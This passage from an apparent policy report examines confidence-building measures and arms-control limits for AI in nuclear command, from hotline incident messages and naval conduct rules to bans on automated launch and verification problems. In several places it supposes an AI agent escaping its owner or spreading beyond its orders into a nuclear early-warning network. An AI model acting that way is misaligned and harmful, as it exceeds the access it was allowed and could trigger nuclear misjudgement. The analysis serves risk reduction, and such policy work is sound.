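If they don't return, the chance rises to about 17%. The American officer should therefore promise only what the contractor can deliver. Russian engineers would also need to check the restored data against their radars, in case an intruder was sending them false data.

Other checkable statements help in the same way. The United States could list technical traces that Russian engineers can look for in their own logs, or keep its bombers on the ground where Russian satellites can see them. An attacker would have to give something up to do either. It would give up least by listing traces, because it could sacrifice one agent and keep a second hidden.

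Denials would also be more credible if Moscow and Washington had a record of honesty with each other, which they lack. Russian officials denied plans to invade Ukraine until shortly before the invasion in February 2022. Russia's denial of election interference, which followed a warning over the cyber channel itself, probably also damaged trust. Governments could start to build a record of honesty by reporting small incidents truthfully. If duty officers did this for a dozen minor events over several years, a later denial would be somewhat more credible.

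A channel can do harm if nobody answers, because silence becomes suspicious once both sides have promised to reply. China refused American calls about a suspected spy balloon in February 2023. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, quoted in The Straits Times, said that no Chinese official wants to talk before the leadership has settled on a response, "which may take days if not longer". Russia also concentrates authority heavily, but the automatic Oreshnik notice shows that its duty officers can send some messages without waiting for a political debate. A first reply to an AI incident would have to be equally automatic. Sisson told VOA that incidents affecting nuclear command systems should then reach both leaders quickly.

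### Rules of conduct for uncrewed vessels

Rules of conduct are meant to prevent incidents, whereas messages help after one has begun. The most successful example of such rules is the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972 after their warships had regularly shadowed and sometimes hit each other in the 1960s. Under the agreement, a ship watching the other side must stay far enough away to avoid a collision. Crews may not simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships. They use agreed signals to announce manoeuvres and to warn that submerged submarines are exercising nearby. Officers from the two navies were to meet every year to review incidents, which kept most complaints out of the newspapers. The Soviet Union signed similar agreements with Britain in 1986 and France in 1989.

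The definitions in the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement fit uncrewed systems badly. A warship must have a commissioned officer in command and a crew under naval discipline, and an aircraft must be a manned military craft. An uncrewed patrol boat might qualify as a naval auxiliary, which the agreement also covers. The agreement does not cover drone aircraft, and it probably doesn't cover an underwater drone launched from a civilian research ship either.

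A second agreement, the 1989 Agreement on the Prevention of Dangerous Military Activities, is closer to the problem of AI in networks. It covers four kinds of conduct by US and Soviet forces: entering the other side's territory by accident, using lasers dangerously, disrupting operations in agreed "special caution areas", and interfering with command and control networks in ways that could cause harm. Forces that detect such interference may tell the other side's forces, which must stop it if they find they are causing it.

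This could almost describe the case of the escaped agent, but the agreement applies in peacetime to forces operating near each other. A contractor's software that reaches a Russian ground station from another continent is neither part of the armed forces nor nearby. The two governments could adopt an understanding that the duty to stop interference applies at any distance when the network serves nuclear warning. This would commit them to respond to complaints, which would be much easier to accept than a ban on the operations themselves.

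The agreements would be most valuable around missile submarines. In March 1993, the American submarine Grayling collided with the Russian missile submarine Novomoskovsk while tracking it in the Barents Sea, even though both had experienced crews. If navies start using large numbers of autonomous vessels to follow submarines, collisions may become more common, and a submarine's captain won't know whether the object beside the hull is a sensor, a weapon or a vessel that has gone off course.

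Navies could extend the definitions in the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement to uncrewed vessels and hold the owner responsible for their actions. They could also ban simulated attacks by these vessels and require them to surface and transmit a signal if they break down. An autonomous vessel would have to recognise the agreed signals, or at least pass them to an operator who could reply.

Keeping a minimum distance is more difficult. The owner of a missile submarine will not reveal where it is, so a rule to stay five kilometres away from it would be impossible to follow in the open ocean. Rules for fixed areas, like the special caution areas of 1989, would avoid this problem. The locations of submarine bases are known, as are the waters submarines must cross when leaving port. Governments could agree to keep autonomous vessels out of those waters, or to give notice before sending them in, without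 disclosing anything about patrols.

Britain and France have the most to gain, because each may have only one submarine on patrol, and an opponent that follows it out of port has found the whole patrolling force. They are not parties to the 1989 agreement and would need their own arrangement with Russia. The rule would also apply to allied vessels waiting outside Russian bases. Western navies would be reluctant to accept this, because they have long valued the ability to track Russian submarines, and the waters outside the bases are the best place to start tracking them.

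### The Vienna Document and its possible extension

The widest set of confidence-building measures in the region, the Vienna Document 2011, covers conventional forces. All 57 OSCE states adopted it, and it is politically binding but not a treaty. It applies in Europe, including Russia west of the Urals, and in Central Asia, but not on American or Canadian territory.

Under the document, each state must send the others a yearly account of its forces, their location and their major weapons. It must give at least 42 days' notice of any exercise involving at least 9,000 troops, 250 tanks, 500 armoured combat vehicles or 250 artillery pieces. If the exercise involves at least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks, the state must also invite observers. Exercises called without warning to the troops involved are exempt from the 42-day requirement, and Russia has used this exemption for very large exercises.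 Each state must accept up to three inspections a year, in which a team of up to four people may spend 48 hours in a chosen area.

If a state sees unusual military activity, it can ask for an explanation, and the other state should reply within 48 hours. The first state can then call a meeting, which should take place within another 48 hours. Ukraine used this procedure in February 2022 to ask about the Russian troops on its borders, but Russia did not give the requested explanation. The procedure did not prevent the invasion, but Russia's failure to explain had some value as a warning. War on the Rocks argues more generally that departures from agreed behaviour can alert others even when the agreement doesn't deter an aggressor.

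Russia is still formally a participant, but it stopped sending data in 2023, which leaves other states with little to check during an inspection. Any extension to AI would therefore start without the active participation of the region's largest nuclear power.

*The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (Miotto, 2025) makes the fullest case for extending the document to AI. Miotto, who works at the OSCE's Conflict Prevention Centre, accepts that nobody will amend the document soon and proposes voluntary measures that borrow from it. He thinks states should concentrate on military hardware, because they will not let rivals inspect their software and experts don't yet know how to test it reliably. In his example of a surveillance drone near a border, the neighbours may care less about how well the navigation software works than about why the drone is there.

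Miotto draws on three chapters of the document. The chapter on defence planning already asks states for information about budgets, doctrine and planned purchases, and they could add what they spend on military AI and which AI-equipped weapons they expect to buy. Senior officers could then discuss the answers at the OSCE's existing seminar on military doctrine. Under the chapter on risk reduction, a state explains dangerous accidents involving its forces to the others through a named contact point. Miotto would apply this to AI failures, such as a drone that strays across a border, and would collect the reports in a shared record. The third chapter requires states to demonstrate new types of major weapons to each other. A government could show how an armoured vehicle finds its own route but would not have to hand over the software.

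The best evidence that confidence-building measures might work for AI comes from cyber security. OSCE states adopted 16 voluntary measures between 2013 and 2016, including exchanges on cyber doctrine and reports of vulnerabilities. They adopted some of these after Russia had seized Crimea, when relations were poor. Research that Miotto cites suggests that even unfriendly states will exchange doctrine, but will not let each other watch cyber exercises.

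The focus on hardware makes the proposal more realistic but limits what it can reveal. A software update can turn a drone that only takes pictures into one that chooses targets, with no visible change. A demonstration held before the update would then mislead the observers. The accident procedure does not have this weakness, because it deals with what the machine did.

The European Leadership Network's version is shorter and closer to nuclear concerns. The network suggests a separate instrument that would begin with voluntary exchanges on national principles for human control, notice of exercises involving autonomous systems, and dedicated procedures for AI incidents. The exchanges on human control could be useful even if Russia did not take part. Britain and France could explain to their neighbours which actions in a nuclear decision they consider critical.

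Neither proposal would cover nuclear command systems. Miotto excludes them and warships because the Vienna Document applies to neither. The European Leadership Network says the OSCE should not seek disclosure of sensitive nuclear systems. This is sensible because the OSCE has 57 members, most without nuclear weapons, and a nuclear power would sooner leave such an exchange than describe its warning software to all of them.

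The proposals could still reduce nuclear risk indirectly. States report combat aircraft under the Vienna Document, and some of those aircraft would carry nuclear bombs in a war. If their squadrons practised with autonomous escorts, advance notice would make a neighbour less likely to mistake the exercise for preparations to strike.

### Twelve measures from a workshop

The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank in California, studied AI in nuclear command for the US State Department. Its report, *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues, 2023), drew on a table-top exercise and discussions with officials, engineers and academics. Players in the exercise trusted human advisers more than AI tools. Some wanted to tell the adversary that their own AI systems were still experimental. Such a statement is a confidence-building measure, although the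 adversary would find it hard to believe.

The study lists twelve measures in four groups:

- Two concern limits on use, one for nuclear command and delivery systems and one for contested areas.
- Four concern safe and responsible use: testing standards, shared principles, the role of humans, and protection against corrupted data.
- Three concern crises: communication channels, emergency teams for AI incidents, and a body to establish who was behind a cyberattack on an AI system.
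- Three concern knowledge: contacts between companies, education for officials, and exchanges of doctrine.

Wehsener and colleagues placed versions of each measure on a scale from less effort and international collaboration to more, but did not rank the measures by how much they would reduce the risk of war. For communication, the scale runs from an American ambassador sending a counterpart a WhatsApp message about an incident with an AI weapon to a line on which the American, Russian and Chinese presidents could discuss it. For testing standards, it runs from a statement by one American official to an agreement with inspections.

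The scale helps governments plan, because they can begin with a small version of a measure and build on it, but it gives little guidance on which measures to prioritise. Officials could hold seminars on AI for years without establishing whom to call when a warning network fails. Since 2023, governments have also concentrated on the easier measures, declaring that humans will remain in control. They have made less progress on crisis measures, although the US–China plan is one.

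The body to identify attackers would address the weakest point in the earlier example, since Russian officials would no longer have to rely on an American denial. But investigators would need access to logs from the damaged warning network and from the suspected agent's owner. They would also need days or weeks, so their findings would help settle a dispute but would come too late for decisions made in the first half hour.

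### Which measures to try first

The table ranks the main options. Usefulness is how far a measure would lower the chance of nuclear use by mistake, intrusiveness is how much secret information a state would have to reveal, and political cost is what leaders would have to concede to a rival or defend at home. The ratings are judgements based on the evidence above.

| Rank | Measure | Usefulness | Intrusiveness | Political cost |
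|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI incident messages on the existing links with Moscow | High | Low | Low |
| 2 | Advance notice of large tests of autonomous agents and of strategic exercises that use AI | Moderate | Low | Low to moderate |
| 3 | Rules for uncrewed vessels, especially near submarine bases | High for Britain and France, moderate for the others | Moderate | High |
| 4 | Voluntary OSCE exchanges on military AI | Low without Russia, moderate with it | Low | Moderate |
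| 5 | Demonstrations of AI-equipped weapons | Low | Low to moderate | Moderate |
| 6 | A joint body to identify the source of attacks | Moderate, but too slow for the first hours | High | Very high |

Incident messages are the first measure to adapt because the equipment and staff already exist and the 1971 agreement already requires half of the exchange. However, they will be useful only if domestic rules make companies report escaped AI agents, since a duty officer can't send a message about an incident the government doesn't know about.

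Advance notices are nearly as easy to provide. A government could announce the dates of a large test of hacking agents and the network addresses they will use, so that a rival that detected them outside the test would know whom to contact. But intelligence services would not announce their real operations, so a rival that found an unlisted agent could not tell whether it was there by accident or for espionage. This makes notices less useful than incident messages.

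The rules for vessels could arguably rank higher, since they protect the forces on which second-strike deterrence depends. They rank third because a navy would have to give up something it values. The OSCE exchanges would require less of states but would also do less to reduce nuclear danger. They may be worth starting among willing states so that a text exists if Russia returns.

Su and colleagues recommend concrete goals that states can reach soon, and a hotline rehearsal would be one. The European Leadership Network wants governments to test hotlines regularly and include AI incidents in their crisis procedures. American and Russian duty officers could spend an afternoon exchanging practice messages, clearly marked as an exercise, about an imaginary AI agent and timing the replies.

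## What could an arms control agreement forbid or limit?

Unlike a hotline message, which can explain an incident, an arms control agreement would restrict some of what governments can build and use, including software. New START restricted the number of weapons. Besides its ceiling on warheads, it allowed each side 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers including those not deployed.

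### Why warhead ceilings don't fit software

Missiles are large, are kept in known places and take months to build. Even so, New START's negotiators needed counting rules. For example, each bomber counted as one warhead, however many it could carry.

It is hard to agree on a unit for counting software. An engineer can copy a program in seconds or merge ten programs into one, so a ceiling of ten AI programs per country would restrict very little. The danger also depends on what a program does. A single copy of a language model could do harm if it ranks strike options for a president, even though a thousand copies in military classrooms may do none. A ceiling on computing power would miss many dangerous cases, because a program that sorts missile tracks, for example, may be small enough to run on ordinary equipment.

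The European Leadership Network's July 2026 commentary similarly argues that warheads and AI need different instruments, because states can reduce and eliminate warheads, but armed forces already use AI in intelligence analysis, planning and cyber operations. A treaty could still set numerical limits for the people and machines around the software, such as a minimum number of people who must approve a launch or a maximum number of uncrewed vehicles that carry nuclear weapons.

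Agreements can limit what a state may possess (its capabilities) or what it may do (its behaviour). The INF Treaty limited capabilities, and the two sides destroyed 2,692 missiles under it. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 included a limit on behaviour. Each side promised not to interfere with the satellites the other used to check compliance, though neither had to give up the ability to blind them.

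Rivals would have much less time to discover banned software than a banned missile. A missile exists for years before anyone fires it, but a government could keep a launch program in storage and install it within hours of a crisis starting. An agreement could instead limit how software is used, which suits tools with many uses. A navy, for example, could keep its sonar software and promise not to use it against certain submarines. But rivals might discover a breach only during the crisis that the promise was meant to prevent.

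The table gives a possible wording for five limits.

| Subject | Draft rule | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | No party will launch a nuclear weapon, or operate a system able to launch one, without a person's decision at the time. | Capability and behaviour |
| Vehicles | No party will put a nuclear weapon on an uncrewed vehicle that can travel for more than six hours before it strikes. | Capability |
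| AI models | No party will use a high-risk model for nuclear warning, decision support or launch during the next five years. | Capability |
| Command networks | No party will let software start an attack on another party's nuclear warning or command network, and each will stop any such attack from its territory. | Behaviour |
| Tracking | No party will use autonomous vessels or aircraft to follow another party's missile submarines or mobile launchers continuously. | Behaviour |

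### Launch without a human decision

A ban on automated launch is the most common proposal. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) suggested a multilateral version. Horowitz is a former Pentagon official who worked on emerging technology. In July 2026, Nobel laureates and other experts meeting at the Vatican adopted the Rome Declaration, which states that an automated system should never make the final decision to launch (Global Nobel Laureates Assembly, *Humanity at the Threshold*, 2026).

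States would argue most over the words "a person's decision at the time". A program that starts a launch and gives an officer 30 seconds to cancel it would break the rule, because nobody has decided to launch. The rule is less clear for a person who acts on instructions written years earlier. Britain would insist that a submarine commander who follows the prime minister's sealed letter is making a human decision. This is reasonable, but Russia could defend its Perimeter system on similar grounds.

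The Soviet Union brought Perimeter into service in the mid-1980s. Its leaders feared that American missiles newly based in West Germany could reach Moscow in under ten minutes and kill them before they could order retaliation. According to former Soviet officers, the leadership would switch the system on during a crisis. Its sensors would then monitor Soviet territory for the light, shock and radiation of nuclear explosions, while the system checked whether its links to the general staff still worked. If it detected explosions and the links had failed, authority to launch passed to a small crew in a deep bunker. The crew could fire command rockets, which carried radio transmitters instead of warheads and flew over the country sending launch orders to the surviving missiles.

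On this account, Perimeter automated the transfer of authority and left the last step to people. Schwartz and Horowitz also describe it as a system that handed launch authority to a lower-level official if it could not reach the leadership.

A state that fears decapitation, an attack that kills its leaders, has an understandable reason to want a system like Perimeter. If retaliation no longer depends on the leaders' survival, an enemy gains less by killing them, and they have less reason to launch on an unconfirmed warning. Such a system could reduce the danger of a hasty launch, provided it never mistook an accident and a communications failure for a war.

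Moscow has never published a technical description of Perimeter, and accounts differ on how much freedom the bunker crew had to refuse to launch. Some describe a fully automatic version, which former officials say the leadership considered and rejected. Viktor Yesin, a retired chief of staff of Russia's missile forces, said in 2018 that the system had been improved, but gave no details. No public evidence establishes whether a human crew still takes the last step or whether the system now uses machine learning.

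The draft rule would probably allow Perimeter as the officers described it and forbid the fully automatic version. Russia would give up more than the others under a stricter rule because it worries more about decapitation. Automation has also drawn interest in the United States, where the analysts Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in 2019 that the country might need its own automated response system because new weapons leave so little time to react.

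### Would an automated threat work?

The Soviet leadership kept Perimeter secret, so it cannot have relied on the system to frighten Washington. But a government that announced an automatic launch system could use it to make threats. Suppose Russia threatened nuclear war over a small country. NATO might doubt the threat, because carrying it out would invite nuclear retaliation. If a machine controlled the launch, the threat would be harder to doubt, because Russia's leaders would have no chance to reconsider. Deterrence theorists compare this to a game of chicken in which one driver throws the steering wheel out of the car.

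*Out of the Loop Again* (2025), a preprint by Schwartz and Horowitz, tested the idea on members of the British public and of Parliament. Participants read a scenario set in 2030, in which Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. President Putin publicly warns NATO not to use missiles or aircraft against Russian forces, but doesn't mention nuclear weapons. Participants then read a version with an explicit threat to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries if NATO did so. In one variant, Putin would decide whether to carry out the threat. In the other, an AI system would launch automatically if Russian sensors detected the NATO action. In both variants, British and American intelligence had confirmed the order. After each version, participants estimated the chance of nuclear use and said whether they would support the NATO strikes anyway.

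The first survey, in September 2023, had 800 participants from the public, with about 400 reading each variant. Automation raised the average estimate of the chance of nuclear use by 12.3 percentage points, and the estimated risk that Russia would use a nuclear weapon by mistake by more than 13 points. With the automated threat, 20% strongly opposed the strikes, compared with 10.9% when Putin kept control.

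A second survey of about 1,060 people in February 2024 was a harder test, because it left out a sentence saying that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. Automation still made the threat more believable, but its effect on support for the strikes was no longer statistically significant.

The third survey, in October 2024, covered 117 members of Parliament, who each read both nuclear variants in random order.

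| MPs' average answers | Vague warning | Nuclear threat, Putin decides | Nuclear threat, machine decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance of nuclear use if NATO strikes | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Opposition to the strikes, on a seven-point scale | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Estimated risk of nuclear use by mistake | Not reported | 26.3% | 28.2% |

The only statistically significant difference between the two nuclear threats was in opposition to the strikes. MPs were about nine percentage points less likely to support them when a machine would decide, or about ten people in this sample. On the seven-point scale, making the nuclear threat explicit had roughly twice the effect of automating it.

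Oddly, MPs became more willing to back down even though they did not find the threat more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates because nobody can bargain with a computer. In the preprint, they add that MPs may have thought such an unusual threat would make backing down easier to justify to voters.

The experiment is reasonable evidence that automation could make a threat somewhat more effective, but not that it would determine the outcome of a crisis. The scenario was hypothetical and the sample of MPs was small. Participants also knew that the system was real, whereas in an actual crisis the British government would first have to work out whether Russia was bluffing.

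Russia would have good reason to bluff. By only claiming to have automated its launch system, it could gain some of the effect without the risk of an accident, and it would never have to show anyone the code. Suppose British leaders saw a 20% chance of nuclear use if Putin decided and a 60% chance if a machine did. If they thought there was a one-in-four chance that the claim was true, their overall estimate would rise to 30%:

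0.75 × 0.20 + 0.25 × 0.60 = 0.30

These figures are illustrative, but they show that a claim can work even when the listener thinks it is probably false. Since the measured benefit of automation is modest and a malfunction could start a nuclear war, most governments would do better to bluff than to build the system. But a bluff could lead NATO to raise its alert level or try to disable a system that didn't exist, and Schwartz and Horowitz expect a government caught lying to have more trouble convincing others later.

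A ban would make it riskier for a state to threaten automated nuclear launch, whether or not it had built the system. The threat works only if the other side hears about it, and under a ban, announcing it would amount to admitting a violation. Other governments could respond with sanctions, which Schwartz and Horowitz recommend threatening in advance. A secret system such as Perimeter would escape this pressure. To discourage secret systems, Schwartz and Horowitz suggest ensuring that states have forces that can survive a first strike, which gives them less need to automate.

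### The bills in Congress

Schwartz and Horowitz also want countries that join a ban to write it into their own law. Members of Congress have tried this since 2023, when Senator Edward Markey and Representatives Ted Lieu, Don Beyer and Ken Buck introduced a bill against autonomous nuclear launch. It would have barred the use of federal money to launch a nuclear weapon with an autonomous system that lacked "meaningful human control". The American Institute of Physics page *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act* lists 20 Democratic and five Republican co-sponsors.

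Executive Gov (2023), a news site for government contractors, explained that the bill would turn the human-control policy of the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review into law. It would therefore not have banned anything the Pentagon intended to do, but it would have made the policy harder for a later president to change. Its stated purpose covered launching a weapon but not developing a system that could launch one. It would also be a poor model for a treaty, because Russia refuses to accept "meaningful human control" in international agreements. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. By then, lawmakers had adopted a weaker statement of policy in section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal 2025.

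Several new bills followed in 2026. In March, Senator Elissa Slotkin proposed barring the Pentagon from using AI to launch nuclear weapons (Office of Senator Slotkin, *Slotkin Legislation Puts Common-sense Guardrails on DOD AI Use Around Lethal Force*, 2026). Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill, introduced in June, would also ban using AI to target them (Office of Senator Gillibrand, *Gillibrand Introduces Groundbreaking New Bill*, 2026).

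The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill on 10 June. The Arms Control Association reported in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) that the draft prohibits AI from any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon" but leaves out Gillibrand's ban on targeting. Under the committee's text, AI could choose every target in a nuclear strike as long as a human decided to launch it.

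Some arms control advocates told Responsible Statecraft that workarounds could make the 2026 bills ineffective. Gillibrand's bill, for example, would not restrict semi-autonomous systems or systems with "defensive purposes". If those exceptions applied to nuclear launch, an American version of Perimeter could qualify under both.

The launch ban was still not law in the autumn. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reported that the House passed its defence bill on 22 July, but that the Senate had not begun debating one after a procedural vote failed. On 22 October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging lawmakers to include limits on military AI.

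### Nuclear-armed vehicles without a crew

A weapon may travel for a long time with nobody aboard, even if a human decided to launch it. Horowitz and Paul Scharre suggested in 2021 that nuclear powers forgo uncrewed platforms for launching nuclear weapons. Russia's nuclear-powered underwater drone, Poseidon, is the obvious test of such a ban. Putin presented it in 2018 as one of several weapons that could get past American missile defences. In October 2025, he said that Russia had launched one from a submarine and run the drone's reactor.

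A ban on "autonomous" nuclear vehicles might fail to cover Russia's Poseidon drone. Russia could reply that it follows a route set by humans to a target chosen by humans, as a cruise missile does. Outsiders don't know how Poseidon navigates, what it does if it loses contact or whether its operators can call it back. A broader ban on every weapon that steers itself after launch would include most modern missiles.

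The draft rule avoids this dispute by limiting travel time. A long-range ballistic missile lands in about half an hour, and most cruise missiles run out of fuel within a few hours. Published estimates of Poseidon's speed vary widely, but even at 200 kilometres an hour a 6,000-kilometre journey would take 30 hours, and at 50 it would take five days. A war could end while the weapon was still on its way, and an order to stop might not reach it because radio waves penetrate seawater poorly.

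A six-hour limit would also cover Burevestnik, Russia's nuclear-powered cruise missile, which the Russian military said flew for about 15 hours in a test in October 2025. The limit could affect the American B-21 bomber, which the Air Force describes as able to accommodate uncrewed operation, by forbidding it from carrying a nuclear weapon without a crew. The United States would lose only that option, while Russia would have to give up two weapons it has spent years developing.

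Russia would therefore want something in return, most likely limits on American missile defence. New START did not cover Poseidon, because it applied to land- and submarine-based ballistic missiles and heavy bombers. Negotiators could instead allow a small number of the drones, since they are large and need special submarines to carry them. Of the five subjects in the table, Poseidon is the best suited to traditional arms control. But a limit would do little about AI in particular, because a Poseidon with very simple software would be just as hard to recall.

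### A moratorium on high-risk models

Bans on automated launch and uncrewed vehicles would not affect the advice a president receives. In her 2023 study for the European Leadership Network, Saltini proposed that nuclear-weapon states quickly agree not to integrate high-risk AI models into NC3, using her scoring system to decide which models are high-risk. She was most concerned about large language models. For less risky models, she recommended that governments hold bilateral talks on human control while outside experts worked on practical ways to ensure oversight.

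Her argument for a moratorium is partly about competition. Officials may install a model they know is unreliable because they fear falling behind a rival. They have less reason to do so if their rivals also agree to wait.

The Rome Declaration seeks a treaty with a similar purpose. The Global Nobel Laureates Assembly called for a ban on the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, control and launch systems, to maintain meaningful human control. This goes further than a ban on automated launch because it could also cover AI used for warning and advice, but it would still allow careful uses. The declaration does not define "reckless", so a government could run some tests, declare the software safe and deny that it had been reckless. A moratorium based on agreed scores would be clearer.

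The scores would have to describe a model's properties and what it does, because a rule that named a technology would soon be out of date. Saltini notes that a better design could replace the transformer, which today's language models use. A rule limited to NC3 would also be easy to get around, because an intelligence agency could run a language model on its own network and send the model's summary to the president. The draft rule therefore applies to warning, decision support and launch, whichever agency runs the software. Negotiators would probably exempt cyber defence, where AI may make nuclear networks safer.

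The parties would also have to decide when the moratorium should end. If it lasted until they all agreed that the models were reliable, any party could keep it going forever. A fixed term of five years, with a decision on renewal, would be easier to accept.

The United States would give up the most under the moratorium because its companies build many of the strongest models. Russia would give up less, since its defence ministry's own researchers see opaque models as unsuited to the missile forces. Britain and France could use the time to study models they might otherwise feel pressed to adopt. The moratorium would require little change from any of the four states if, as the public record suggests, none of them yet uses a language model to advise on nuclear decisions. It would become harder to accept once crews and planners depended on one.

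### Attacks that software starts

A moratorium would apply to a state's own systems but leave its rivals free to attack them. After the Hugging Face breach, governments have reason to forbid attacks that software launches on its own against nuclear networks. The draft rule also requires each party to stop such an attack from its territory, because the AI agent responsible may belong to a company rather than the state.

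The difficult cases involve orders that are too broad. Suppose an officer orders an agent to disable an air-defence network during a conventional war, and the agent spreads to an early-warning station that shares the same ground link. A human ordered the operation but not the attack on the station. To prevent this, officers would have to put nuclear networks off limits before releasing an agent. They could do so only if they knew which networks were nuclear, and a government that published a list of its nuclear networks would also help attackers find them.

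Forbidding only attacks that software starts would let intelligence services and militaries keep their planned operations, so much of the danger would remain. *Out of the Loop Again* summarises war games by Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues in which many players who could exploit a weakness in an opponent's nuclear command network did so. In one scenario, between 11% and 21% of the groups with this ability launched a nuclear attack. The summary doesn't compare them with groups that lacked it, so it doesn't establish that the ability caused the attacks. But the players were military officers, officials and academics, which suggests that people are also tempted to order these cyber operations themselves.

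The Global Nobel Laureates Assembly called on states to prevent cyber operations against nuclear command, control and communications, including those that humans order. This broader rule makes more sense, because disabling a warning centre is equally dangerous whether a human or an AI system orders it. All four powers would gain some protection. The states with the best cyber forces would lose the most, particularly if they plan to disrupt satellites that serve both conventional and nuclear forces. Spying would remain a problem, because an intruder who is only reading data could later damage the network.

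### Tracking submarines and mobile launchers

Su and colleagues recommend that nuclear-armed states identify which attributes of AI systems they find destabilising, including for deterrence. The ability to track a rival's second-strike forces would be a natural candidate. During the Cold War, Soviet negotiators suggested zones where navies would not hunt missile submarines, but the United States was not interested.

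Britain and France could gain a great deal from a limit on tracking submarines. If an opponent had a 90% chance of finding each submarine, a country with one at sea would have a 10% chance of keeping it hidden. A second submarine would raise the chance that at least one stayed hidden to 19%, if the two searches were independent. A limit that cut the chance of finding each submarine to 50% would give a single submarine a 50% chance of staying hidden, at much lower cost than sending out a second.

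Russia would gain as well, at the US Navy's expense, and NATO would worry about protecting its shipping. A sonar program that recognises missile submarines can also recognise the attack submarines that threaten convoys, and a crew may have to follow a contact for hours before it knows which kind it has found. The draft rule forbids only continuous tracking by autonomous vehicles, so it would allow these encounters and would not restrict crewed submarines.

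A wide ban on monitoring mobile launchers would undermine arms control, because governments use satellite photographs of missile bases to count a rival's weapons. Daily photographs can support a count without revealing where each launcher will be an hour later. As companies and governments put up more satellites, AI could combine the images into a nearly continuous track of each launcher. Negotiators would have to limit how often a party could observe the same launcher, but the same satellites are also used for weather forecasting, farming and conventional military intelligence.

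A limit on tracking would address a larger danger than a ban on automated launch, but it would require much greater concessions from the United States. The most realistic part of such a limit would cover autonomous vessels near submarine bases, and governments could build on the older naval conduct agreements.

### Is a narrow ban worth having?

Supporters of a ban on automated launch argue that it would set a norm and require states to give up little. Critics reply that it forbids something nobody plans to do. The ban would have permitted the Soviet early-warning system that produced the false alarm of 1983, because humans still had to decide whether to launch. For the same reason, it would permit a language model that advised a president to strike.

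The critics are right about the main risks but too confident that nobody will plan an automatic launch system. Moscow built most of one, American analysts have argued for another, and the British surveys suggest that announcing one could bring some advantage. Colonel General Karakaev said only that replacing humans in Russia's nuclear decisions was "currently impractical". A ban is also easier to negotiate before any military depends on such a system.

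The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 is an encouraging precedent. It banned nuclear weapons in orbit when neither superpower had deployed any there. In 2024, American officials said that Russia was developing a nuclear anti-satellite weapon, which Moscow denied. The treaty did not prevent this suspicion, but it gave other governments a clear rule to cite against putting such a weapon in orbit.

A different treaty supports the critics' fear that an easy agreement will replace a harder one. In 1963, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Radioactive fallout declined and public pressure eased, but the three governments kept testing underground for decades. A ban on automated launch could likewise let leaders claim they had dealt with AI while adding it to their warning systems.

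The ban is still worth seeking, because it would give a state more to lose by making an automated nuclear threat and would require little of the four powers. To keep it from replacing a broader agreement, negotiators could include a date by which the parties must begin talks on warning and targeting. The 1963 treaty mentioned an end to all testing as a goal but set no date, and governments did not finish negotiating a comprehensive ban until 1996.

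## Could anyone check that an agreement was being kept?

New START limited objects that inspectors could see and count. The United States and Russia gave every missile and heavy bomber an identification number and exchanged lists of them twice a year. Inspectors gave at least 32 hours' notice before arriving in the country and named the base they would visit only after they arrived. The host then had an hour to stop moving missiles there. At the base, inspectors chose a missile and counted the objects on its nose, which the host could cover to hide their shape. If the host said that one of these objects wasn't nuclear, inspectors could check it with a radiation detector. Between visits, each side used satellites to look for new silos and submarines.

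These methods work for large objects. According to *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025), they are insufficient for warheads themselves, which any treaty on whole stockpiles would have to count. Software is even harder to check because engineers can copy or replace it within minutes, and the programs in question are inside a state's most secret systems.

Nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that experts on both sides can compare with an objective standard. AI has no equivalent, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026). Researchers are trying to use a neural network's internal values to predict what it will do, but their methods don't yet give results that all experts would accept as conclusive.

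### What an inspection gives away

An inspection that shows a state isn't cheating may also show an enemy how to attack it. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argued in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this trade-off between transparency and security is the main obstacle to arms control. Inspectors need enough access to have a good enough chance of discovering cheating, but not so much that their side gains too large a military advantage, and sometimes no level of access meets both conditions.

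Between the world wars, the great powers limited their battleships without any inspections, because each ship took years to build and spies and reporters could see the work. They failed to limit aircraft and armies. Factories could switch quickly from civilian to military aircraft, so a limit would have needed inspectors, and Britain feared that inspectors would discover how low its stocks of war material had fallen. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) explains that civilian uses of military technology still complicate arms control, because states want to limit the weapon without losing the civilian benefits.

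The INF Treaty shows how negotiators can ease the trade-off. The United States first proposed inspections at any time and place, then realised that it couldn't accept Soviet inspectors in its most sensitive factories. The two sides settled for narrower access, including a sensor at a production plant that showed only whether a departing missile was of the banned type. Both knew that this left room for some violations.

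Coe and Vaynman also give a formula for when a deal can survive without inspections. A government tempted to cheat will keep the deal if:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

S is the value the deal creates, which the government would lose if caught. λ is the chance that a secret programme succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other side detects it first. G is the gain from having the new weapon, k is the cost of the programme, and δ gives future benefits less weight than present ones.

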